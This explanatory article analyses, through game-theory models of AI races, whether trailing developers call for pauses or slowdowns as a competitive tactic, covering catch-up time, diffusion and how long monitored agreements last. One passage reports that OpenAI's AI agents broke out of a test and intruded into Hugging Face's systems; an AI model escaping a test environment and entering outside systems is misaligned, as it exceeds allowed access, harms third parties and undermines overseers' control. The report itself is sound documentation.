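# Calls for coordinated restraint as a competitive tactic by trailing developers

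## The accusation and the terms needed to judge it

A company that has fallen behind in a technology race sometimes asks all the competitors to stop, slow down or accept a common safety rule. It cites danger as its reason, but critics suspect that it wants to change the pace because it cannot win at the current one. People have made this accusation about arms treaties and industrial standards, and they now make it about artificial intelligence (AI).

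Suppose two developers, A and B, build the same kind of AI system, and B's best system is about as good as the one A had six months ago. B proposes that both stop work for a year because the next generation of systems could be dangerous. A's managers will notice that B gives up little by stopping, since it was already behind. During the year, B can study A's products, hire A's staff and finish the data centres it needs. If the stop covers only the most advanced systems, B may even be free to catch up with A while A has to wait. So B would have a reason to propose the stop even if it didn't believe the danger was real.

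Now suppose the danger is real, and the next systems have a one in ten chance of causing an accident that would ruin A, B and many bystanders. Suppose also that a year of safety work would halve that chance. The work would help just as much whether B proposed it out of fear or envy. A might still have good reasons to refuse (B might cheat, or both might waste the year), but those reasons would have to come from the terms of the stop.

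### Leads and limits

A is the *leader*, the developer whose best system is currently the most capable. B is a *trailing developer*, one in the same race whose best system is less capable than the leader's. This includes the developer in second place, even if it is far ahead of the other twenty. The *capability gap* is the difference in capability between the two at a given moment. The *lead* is that gap measured in time, or how long ago the leader was as capable as the trailing developer is now. A's lead over B is six months. *Catch-up time* is how long the trailing developer would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped today. For B, it could be longer than six months because B has fewer chips, or shorter because B can copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of an AI race, starts with a follower six months behind and twelve months away from catching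 up.

A *restraint proposal* is any call for several developers to pause, slow down or accept a common standard. A *pause* is a temporary stop to work that increases capability. A *slowdown*, usually called "pacing" in the AI debate of 2026, is continued development at a deliberately lower speed. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it.

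A *threshold* is a level of capability or computing power above which a limit applies. The open letter of March 2023, which Elon Musk signed, combined a threshold with a pause. According to Digital Trends, it demanded a halt of at least six months on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. A *standard* is a common rule about how developers work, such as which tests they run or who they let inspect their work. It doesn't directly limit how fast they work, though meeting it takes time and money. Amodei's first step, outside evaluators with employee-like access to every frontier company, is a standard.

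A limit can change the distance between developers without changing their order. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood of August 2026 to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when every driver slows behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. He warned that the analogy was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement. It is still relevant here because the cars bunch up behind a safety car, so the leader keeps first place but loses most of the lead.

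### The race as a game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own choice.

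The best-known game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies it to two countries racing to build an AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or speeds up by neglecting safety. The country that builds the AI first gains more than the other. A country that speeds up alone is more likely to be first, but if either speeds up, the risky system endangers everyone.

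In this invented example, the first prize is worth 10 and the second 2, a player who holds back alone has a one in four chance of coming first, and the shared harm is 1. For now, A and B start level. Each cell gives A's expected payoff, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If A and B both hold back, each has an even chance of 10 or 2, which averages 6. If A races while B holds back, A averages 8, less the harm of 1, which leaves 7. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 5 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if both held back.

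Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term "prisoner's dilemma" to the AI companies in July 2026. By then, more than 1,200 employees had signed a petition saying that competitive pressure kept any laboratory from slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies wanted rules that would bind all of them at once. Anthropic had made a similar point in a June post, arguing that without coordination, a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company also wanted *verification*, a means for parties to check that the others are keeping an agreement, so that nobody could secretly use the slowdown to get ahead.

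This somewhat weakens the common charge that a developer is a hypocrite if it calls for everyone to stop while carrying on itself. In the table, a player who holds back alone drops to 3 and does not remove the danger, since the other player's racing is enough to cause it. A frightened developer and an opportunistic one would both carry on while asking for a joint stop, quite possibly in the same words.

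### What a shared danger changes

If the harm in the table were zero, each developer would get 6 if both held back or both raced, and a developer racing alone would get 8 while the other got 4. Every cell would total 12, so one developer could gain only what the other lost, and no agreement could leave both better off. A restraint proposal could then only be an attempt to take more of the prize, and a proposal from B would nearly prove the accusation against it. With the harm at 1, the total is 12 if both hold back and 10 in every other cell, so an agreement to hold back can leave both better off than if both raced.

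Raise the harm to 3 and the game itself changes. Racing alone now brings 5, less than the 6 from holding back together, so holding back is the best response to a rival who holds back. Both racing is still an equilibrium as well: once the other player races, the harm is coming anyway, and joining in at least improves the odds of the prize. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Their condition for the prisoner's dilemma, written with W for the first prize, L for the second, x for the chance that a player holding back alone comes first and c for the shared harm, is

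(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c.

With the numbers above, the left side is 2. If the harm is less than 2, each player is tempted to break an agreement even if the other keeps it. If the harm is greater than 2, each wants to keep the agreement, provided it can be sure the other will too.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, measures the danger decision-makers perceive as the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If a player thinks that disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to the cooperative kind at a probability of 10 per cent. For a player who values victory as highly as they fear disaster, the threshold is 50 per cent. This partly explains why Hunter Ash, to whom the essay responds, thinks an agreement is hopeless unless the chance of doom is well above one half, and the two sides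 may disagree less about the danger than about the value of winning.

So far A and B have started level, but the accusation concerns developers who start unequal. Suppose that A is ahead and has a four in five chance of coming first if both race. Racing is then worth 8.4 to A and 3.6 to B, before subtracting the harm. Suppose also that the pause B proposes would let B draw level, so that each could expect 6 afterwards. If the harm is 1, A would get 7.4 from racing and 6 from the pause, while B would rise from 2.6 to 6. A is then right, from its own standpoint, to call the proposal a grab. If the harm is 3, racing leaves A with only 5.4, and the pause is better for both. A gains from the pause whenever the harm exceeds 2.4. B gains in both cases and may have the same reasons for asking, so A cannot judge the value of the offer by the character of the person making it.

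### The opposite accusation

When Amodei published his essay in September 2026, most critics made the reverse accusation, that limits protect the leader. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and that its chief executive was proposing to make the whole industry adopt the testing and auditing Anthropic already had. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported the worry that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as many others were trying to catch up. An article from The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, said that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller firms, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times said in *How US AI executives'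 calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that its investigation had found the real motive to be "maintaining market dominance". China trails the United States in the race, so this accuser has an interest too.

Both accusations can be right, each about a different proposal. A one-year pause that applies only to systems at A's level holds back A. A costly audit before every release is hardest on the developer with the least money, which is seldom the leader. If there is a third developer, C, far behind the others, B could propose a pause at the frontier together with strict chip controls, which would help B gain on A while holding C back. Real proposals have this ambiguity. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, whose company xAI also competes with Anthropic, both welcomed Amodei's call. A critic judging only by each company's position would have had to accuse the leader of protecting its lead and the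 other two of trying to erase it, based on the same essay.

### Motive, advantage and merit

Arguments about these proposals tend to conflate three questions: why the proposer is making the proposal, whom it would favour, and whether it would reduce the danger. Evidence about the proposer's motives comes from its conduct, such as what it said when its position was different. Whom the proposal would favour depends on its terms and on where each developer stands. Whether it would reduce the danger depends on engineering and enforcement. That assessment has to include bystanders' losses, which a table of A's and B's payoffs omits, so a pause could be right even if it is bad for A.

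Karpf is unusual in judging Amodei's sincerity, Anthropic's interests and the merit of the proposals separately. He thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine, that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that they are "potentially good ideas". He objects to the enforcement, and this objection doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. He argues that banks tolerate resident supervisors because the government makes them, whereas evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of what its staff earn will end up applying for jobs there.

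David Sacks, who chairs the White House's council of science and technology advisers, said that nobody should pretend the motive for slowing down is altruistic, according to the Korean news report *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (정, 2026). He also said that companies that think superintelligence is dangerous can simply agree not to build it. His first remark leaves open whether slowing down would help. Whether companies make the agreement he describes is a fair but imperfect test of their sincerity, because Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

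Motive does bear on a proposal's merit in one case, when the audience has to take the proposer's word for the danger. If B says that an unreleased system frightened B's staff but shows nobody the system, B's reasons for saying so are part of the evidence. They matter much less when outsiders can see the danger. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune noted that Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Readers can therefore accept that the intrusion happened whether or not they think OpenAI is sincere.

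A *tactical call* is a restraint proposal made mainly for the competitive advantage it would bring the proposer. A *sincere call* is one the proposer would still make without that advantage, even if they know they will profit from it. Most proposers have both competitive and other reasons, and some say so. Amodei recommends coordination partly because it would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The article in EconoTimes takes the industry's alarm seriously but also lists other benefits a slowdown might bring the big companies, including a delay to stricter laws, a rest for overstretched laboratories and a respectable excuse if progress stalls anyway. Different reasons can also explain different parts of one proposal. For example, B may call for a pause out of fear but set the threshold just above its own best system out of self-interest.

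## What a developer gains or loses when everyone slows down

A developer with mixed motives still has to decide whether restraint is worth having, and the recent models of AI races put that decision into numbers. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the payoff to a country in a race is

(1 − p)(Y + χZ) − c.

Here p is the chance of a disaster that destroys everything at stake, Y is the value of surviving, whoever wins, Z is the prize for winning, χ is the share of the prize the country can expect, and c is the cost of development. The formula applies equally to a company. Restraint can lower p, raise or lower χ, and save some of c, so a developer's gain splits into safety, position and cost.

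### Safety, position and cost

In the model's example, two countries with Y = 1 and Z = 4 each expect half the prize. If both race, the chance of disaster is 0.4 and each spends 0.8. If both pause, the chance is 0.1 and each spends 0.2. Each country gets 1 from racing and 2.5 from pausing, a gain of 1.5. Of that gain, 0.9 comes from lower danger and 0.6 from lower spending. None of it comes from a change in position, because the pause in this model leaves each country's share of the prize unchanged.

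A pause that reduces danger without changing each developer's expected share of the prize favours whoever is ahead. If A expects 0.8 of the prize and B expects 0.2, the same fall in danger is worth 1.26 to A and only 0.54 to B, because A has more to lose in a disaster. The suspicion that trailing developers call for a pause to gain a competitive advantage therefore applies only to pauses that change the shares.

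Suppose restraint raises B's share from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers A's from 0.8 to 0.6. If racing carries a danger of 0.4, B's payoff from racing, before costs, is 0.6 × (1 + 0.2 × 4), or 1.08. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| | A, racing → restraint | B, racing → restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint cuts the danger from 0.4 to 0.1 | 2.52 → 3.06 | 1.08 → 2.34 |
| Restraint cuts the danger from 0.1 to 0.05 | 3.78 → 3.23 | 1.62 → 2.47 |

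As in the earlier example of an unequal race, B gains either way and A gains only when the danger is high. When the danger is high, A loses 0.72 through its weaker position but gains 1.26 in safety. When it is lower, A loses about as much through position (0.76) but gains only 0.21 in safety. Position accounts for 57 per cent of B's gain when the danger is high and 89 per cent when it is lower, so a trailing developer's call to slow down looks more purely competitive as the shared danger falls.

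A and B may also disagree about which row they are in. If B thinks the danger is 0.4 and A thinks it is 0.1, B will consider A reckless for refusing and A will consider B's alarm a pretext, even though both are reasoning correctly from their own estimates.

A gains from restraint only if it raises the chance of survival by a larger factor than it shrinks what A stands to keep. Here A's stake falls from 4.2 to 3.4, so the chance of survival has to rise by about 24 per cent, relative to its level under racing. If the danger from racing is below 19 per cent, even a pause that removed it completely would leave A worse off on these terms.

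These thresholds depend heavily on Y. If A valued survival at 12, three times the prize, instead of 1, it would break even on the second pause, and above 12 it would gain. Nobody has measured Y or Z, and *Agreements Have a Clock* presents its values as illustrative, so an outsider cannot infer from A's lead alone that a pause would hurt A. When the model's costs are included, each developer saves 0.6 by pausing, which turns A's loss of 0.55 in the second case into a gain of 0.05. A company that has leased its data centres for years ahead would save much less.

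How much a lead improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize is also an assumption. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories and assumes that a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals then wins 55 per cent of the time. If a pause erased that lead, its chance would fall to a third, and each rival's would rise from about 22 per cent to a third. Gan chose the multiplier to reproduce an assumed speed of racing, so it isn't an estimate of the real market. Where customers switch easily to the newest model, a lead is worth less and a trailing developer gains less by erasing it.

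### Who would keep to a pause

The example so far assumes that B gets a larger share, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which each side chooses whether to pause. Two countries, one ahead of the other, compete to build superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which harms both countries. Pausing is temporary, so a country that pauses can still win, and if it does, the result is safe. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale.

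The model has four possible situations. In "Preemption" both countries race, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause. "Trust" is the coordination game again, where both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the trailing country races.

The formulas become quite simple if the winner takes everything and both countries are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both countries behave alike. A country will keep to a joint pause if C is at least 5.2q − 1, and it will pause even while its rival races if C is at least 19.7q − 1. That gives these ranges of C:

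| | Countries level | Leader has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.0 |
| Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Leader pauses, other races | never | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.7 |

With these settings, Subversion appears only when the leader's chance of winning exceeds about 79 per cent. Such a leader expects to win even if it is careful, and its care will probably decide whether the world gets a safe system. The trailing country is unlikely to win, but racing would improve its chances a good deal, and if a disaster happens, its carelessness probably won't be the cause.

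A joint pause leaves each country's odds of winning the same as in a joint race and removes the danger of losing control. The trailing country therefore prefers a joint pause to a joint race, however small C is. It could propose a pause sincerely, without hoping to catch up during it, and still be more tempted than the leader to break it. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would keep to a joint pause even if losing control did it no harm beyond the lost win, while the trailing country would keep to it only if C were above 3.7. On this account, the leader should worry less about why the trailing country proposed the pause than about whether it will comply.

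A pause is easier to keep when winning brings less of an advantage over losing. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the value of a win, the C that evenly matched rivals need to keep a joint pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible has about the same effect.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that each country chooses once, that both know the size of the gap and agree on C, and that the race ends when either finishes. Roussel and colleagues also argue that C is rising in practice, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. Those sources show growing concern, but they don't show what a government would give up for safety. Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. That matters more for their reading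 of the polls than for their formulas, which anyone can check.

### A trailing firm that never slows

A leader's greatest fear about a pause is subversion. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) identifies conditions under which a profit-seeking leader would still choose to wait for its rival.

In the model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete stop up to the same maximum. Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of public institutions, advances by itself at a fixed rate below that maximum. A disaster is possible only while the industry's best system is ahead of safety, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

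In one equilibrium of this game, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the trailing firm races at full speed until it draws level. The leader may run ahead at first but then waits. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance only as fast as safety does. The trailing firm's racing adds no danger, because danger depends only on the most advanced system. It even helps, because the leader would find waiting less attractive if the follower were slower. So in this model, a trailing developer can want the leader to stop while continuing at full speed itself, without acting in bad faith. The leader loses its lead but prefers that to a race that could destroy its business.

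Whether pacing is stable depends on how the danger of racing compares with the profit from it. Let α be the proportional rise in a firm's profit from one unit of its own progress, β the proportional fall from one unit of its rival's, and g the speed of safety as a fraction of full speed. Racing adds 1 − g units of progress per unit of time compared with keeping to the pace of safety, so if both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate, is below that figure, firms that start level on the safety line cannot sustain pacing. If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down reduces the firm's profit growth by (1 − g)α. When the danger is above this higher figure, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between the two figures, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of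 each other.

A numerical example from the middle range shows what is at stake for A. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and Fudenberg and Koh set the danger at 0.9. The leader is slightly ahead and level with safety. If it slows down and the other firm also slows down once it catches up, both are safe from then on. If the other firm keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. A could therefore believe in the danger and still reasonably turn B down, because a bare call for a pause doesn't establish what B will do after catching up.

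The result depends on some generous assumptions, including that safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms spend on it. If the best system is already far ahead of safety, the leader would lose too much profit by waiting, so it races on. The assumption that only the best system is dangerous matters most, because a careless B could cause a disaster with a system weaker than A's. *Agreements Have a Clock* instead treats the follower's system as dangerous once it passes a certain level, so a follower that races through the leader's pause can become a threat to everyone. However, the firms here count only their own lost profits, and they would find restraint easier if they also cared about harm to the public.

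Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. When outsiders see a firm's progress only after a delay, the firm can speed up unnoticed and keep the lead it builds. At moderate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models stopping as permanent. In that model, firms facing a high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals do. If they cannot monitor each other well, the game becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will quit first. Each firm then has reason to urge its rival to stop while carrying on itself, whether it is ahead or behind.

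### Slowing alone and slowing together

Developers that ask for a joint limit usually say that slowing down alone would achieve little. Gan estimates how little, using a model in which three identical laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They start with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race at the assumed speed, they spend half their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they spend 0.06 per cent, finish in 69 months and face a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

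Gan traces the difference to two causes. The first is competition. A laboratory that finishes earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of the prize, but the prize gets no bigger. The second is that each laboratory adds to a danger that threatens all three but counts only the harm to itself. Both causes increase the reduction in accumulated hazard that a laboratory would require to accept a month's delay. For the three together, the only drawback of a delay is the wait, so a month is worth taking if it lowers the hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A single laboratory would require 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 compensates for the wait, 0.5 arises because the laboratory ignores two thirds of the danger it creates, and 7.5 comes from the competition.

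No single figure gives the contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, because the contest and the shared hazard multiply each other's effects. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap, while removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39 per cent.

If one laboratory adopts the 0.06 per cent limit alone, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. A laboratory is therefore right to say that it cannot solve the problem alone, but in this model its restraint would still cut the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. By refusing, it would be giving up that reduction to keep its chance of the prize.

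The excuse is stronger in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), where the danger depends only on the least restrained developer. Holding back alone therefore makes nobody safer, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In every equilibrium where developers don't randomise, they all end up with the same level of restraint, and the one that values winning most determines which levels are possible. A cautious developer can reduce the danger only by getting the others to agree. How far to believe a company that makes this excuse depends on whether dangers add up across developers, as Gan assumes, or come only from the least restrained one.

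The two economists also disagree about how an extra competitor affects risk, which matters if a pause would save a struggling developer from dropping out. In Polborn's model, developers can be most reckless when there are only two of them, because in a larger field a small extra push is less likely to change who wins. Gan calculates a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. The chance rises because each extra laboratory leaves the others with a smaller share of the danger to worry about and one more rival to take the prize from.

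When Gan lowers the danger of full-speed racing from 75 to 25 per cent, the common rule reduces that danger by 21 percentage points instead of 69. As in the example of A and B, a joint limit adds less safety when the danger is smaller, so any effect it has on a developer's competitive position matters more.

In the model, the incentive to race disappears only if laboratories follow a common rule on research or immediately publish every discovery that makes AI more capable. Spending more on safety isn't enough. When Gan requires every laboratory to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, up from 5 per cent, the laboratories raise the share they use for research to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Publication works because it stops any laboratory from getting ahead, so a real leader would be unlikely to welcome it.

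The model cannot be used to test that objection, because its laboratories are identical and none has a lead to lose. It is better evidence on why everyone might want a joint limit than on who would benefit from one. The figures of 75 per cent and 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed.

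### Giving up, leapfrogging and drawing level

Older theory on patent races covers what trailing firms do when no agreement is on offer. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that a firm may give up as soon as it is behind, however small the gap. In its model, research is profitable for one firm but not for two that both carry on to the end. As the firms gain experience, the leader is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. From then on the leader will not quit, so the follower will have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower leaves at the start to save its money. It might have won the patent by luck, but it leaves anyway because it can never become the favourite.

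The follower stays in the race if it has some way to leapfrog the leader. Research in stages can provide one, since whoever makes a preliminary invention first becomes the favourite for the patent. Secrecy provides another. In a version of the model where firms see each other's progress one period late, a firm two steps behind quits. When the finish is near enough, a firm one step behind chooses at random between quitting and working at a faster, more expensive pace, and two level firms both work at the faster pace. As the delay shrinks towards zero, any gap makes the follower quit, and the leader continues at the slower, cheaper pace.

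In other models, the trailing firm matters a little more. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added uncertainty about technical progress and found that the follower still mattered. The leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reached a similar result for a two-stage race, in which both firms work harder if the follower catches up. People seem to behave this way too. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), pairs of volunteers competed in a laboratory patent race, and average effort was highest among those who were tied.

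A restraint proposal gives a trailing developer an alternative to quitting or taking large risks to catch up quickly. The competitive benefit is greatest for a close second, which could catch up while the leader waits. A developer so far behind that it has almost no chance of winning with or without a pause gains little competitively, so nearly all its benefit is safety. Suspicion of tactical motives should therefore be strongest toward the developer just behind the leader, unless the pause is long enough to give those further behind a realistic chance of winning.

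The patent models also suggest an objection to catch-up pauses that doesn't depend on A's self-interest. If effort peaks when rivals are level, a pause that lets B draw level could lower the danger while it lasts but lead to the most intense racing afterward. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that the temptation to race is greatest near parity. Yet in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, drawing level allows both firms to slow down together. Patent races differ in having no shared disaster, so level firms risk only defeat and the cost of their research. Two level AI developers would have a reason to hold back, but only if both still thought the next system dangerous when the pause ended. An AI developer in second place would also be better off than the loser of a patent race, since it could still sell its products.

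## How a lead shrinks during a pause

If A pauses, how soon B could catch up depends on how far behind it is and where its progress comes from. B will keep improving if it invents its own methods, but if it copies A, it will gradually run out of things to copy.

### Research and diffusion

*Diffusion* is the spread of the leader's knowledge to others through publications, hiring, copying and use of its products. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google, according to Lawfare. A newer channel is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* attributes much of China's progress to distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The group expects an American slowdown to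 slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal.

*Agreements Have a Clock* combines research and diffusion in one formula. G is the capability gap when A stops, in points on some scale. B's own research adds *a* points per month, and diffusion closes the remaining gap at a rate of δ per month. B's total speed therefore starts at *a* + δG and falls as the gap closes.

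To find when the gap reaches zero, add a/δ to it. The gap shrinks by a + δG a month, which is δ times (G + a/δ), so the sum G + a/δ shrinks at the constant proportional rate δ. By the time B draws level, the sum has fallen to a/δ, a fall by a factor of 1 + δG/a. Write u for δG/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment A stops. The catch-up time is then

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

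Suppose that A is 30 points ahead, B's own research adds 1 point a month, and δ is 2/15, or about 13 per cent a month. Diffusion adds 4 points a month at first, so u is 4 and B initially moves at 5 points a month. If A was also moving at 5 points a month before the pause, its lead was 30/5, or six months. But B takes 7.5 × ln 5, or 12.1 months, to catch up, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows.

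| Months after A stops | Gap (points) | B's speed (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

B closes about two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest, because by then most of its progress has to come from its own research. If all of B's 5 points a month had come from its own research, it would have caught up in six months.

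The calibrated model in *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, based on the AI Futures Project's judgement that the United States was four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. In the model, these two figures are consistent only if diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The required share falls as the lead grows. If speeds are constant and the catch-up time is 12 months, it is 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

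Nobody has measured how much of Chinese companies' progress depends on American models, and people disagree about it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reported that federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts thought this was not the only explanation for their progress. If Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, the United States may be able to pause for longer than its lead suggests, but if their progress comes mostly from more efficient methods of their own, a six-month lead would allow a pause of little more than six months.

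A leader can also lengthen the catch-up time. In the calibrated model, halving the rate of diffusion raises it from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

### A leader that slows down

Suppose that A keeps moving, at ν points a month. The gap then changes by ν − a − δG a month, and it drifts towards the level at which this is zero:

G* = (ν − a) / δ.

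If A moves at least as fast as B's own research (ν ≥ a), B never overtakes it. If A is slower, B eventually passes it unless A finishes first. This condition doesn't depend on B's copying, because B has nothing left to copy once it draws level.

A slowdown can leave the order of the developers unchanged and still remove most of the time the leader could later pause without being overtaken. In the example above, A could slow from 5 points a month to 2 and stay ahead indefinitely, but the gap would shrink towards 7.5 points. The time A could later stop completely without being overtaken would fall with it, from 12.1 months towards 5.2. If A slowed to half a point a month, B would overtake it after 16.5 months.

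In the calibrated model, a follower with the same capability as the leader does its own research at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Because research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, the leader could cut the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50 per cent to about 0.86 per cent without losing first place. The limit of 0.06 per cent that suited three identical laboratories with no outside competitor would be too strict, because a foreign follower would pass them after about 13.6 months.

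### When both sides stop

If both developers keep to a pause, the capability gap stays the same. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, both sides stop their own capability research and stop adopting each other's advances. Their stocks of chips keep growing, however, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a side that cheated could do research twice as fast after a year and four times as fast after two.

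If B began a secret programme a year into the pause, its own research would add 2 points a month instead of 1, and the simple formula, which is a fair approximation, gives a catch-up time of 7.5 × ln 3, or 8.2 months. After two years, the catch-up time would be 7.5 × ln 2, or 5.2 months. The full model, which also lets computing power grow while the follower is catching up, gives 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. A six-month pause, the minimum proposed in the 2023 open letter, would reduce the catch-up time only to 10.25 months.

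After a long pause, a trailing developer that never cheated is a greater threat than its test scores suggest. The change is larger for a rival that resembles the leader. A follower that was six months behind, copied nothing and had as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 2.4 months after one year and 1.2 months after two.

This puts a time limit on cooperation. In the model, a country gets 2.5 from a joint pause and 3.2 from cheating successfully. If its rival discovers the cheating in time, it gets 1, the same as from racing. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring it takes to reach that figure. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. With the costs in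 the example, the required monitoring exceeds that limit when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never worth starting |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
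| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader expects 55 per cent of the prize in a race, instead of 50 | 10.8 |
| Follower owes 59 per cent of its progress to its own research, instead of 19 | 2.5 |
| Follower owes all its progress to its own research | never worth starting |

The payoffs and monitoring costs are invented, so the exact month means little, but the direction of each change is more informative. An agreement lasts longest when the follower relies on copying and has much less computing power than the leader, and is hardest to sustain between near equals.

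Deterrence is weak even while the agreement lasts. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery, a cheat has a 68 per cent chance of success, and a government that wanted better odds would have to pay for more monitoring. The example also assumes lower risks than the scenario it is based on, in which racing carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would at first rather stay paused than resume racing, so its threat to resume would deter nobody. Cooperation would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race more survivable.

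The growth of computing power is another assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites a doubling every six months since the early 2010s in the computing power used to train machine-learning models. That isn't quite the same as a developer's total stock of chips. Companies might also order fewer chips once they could no longer use them to train better models, and the lead would then shrink more slowly.

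### What a trailing developer can do within the rules

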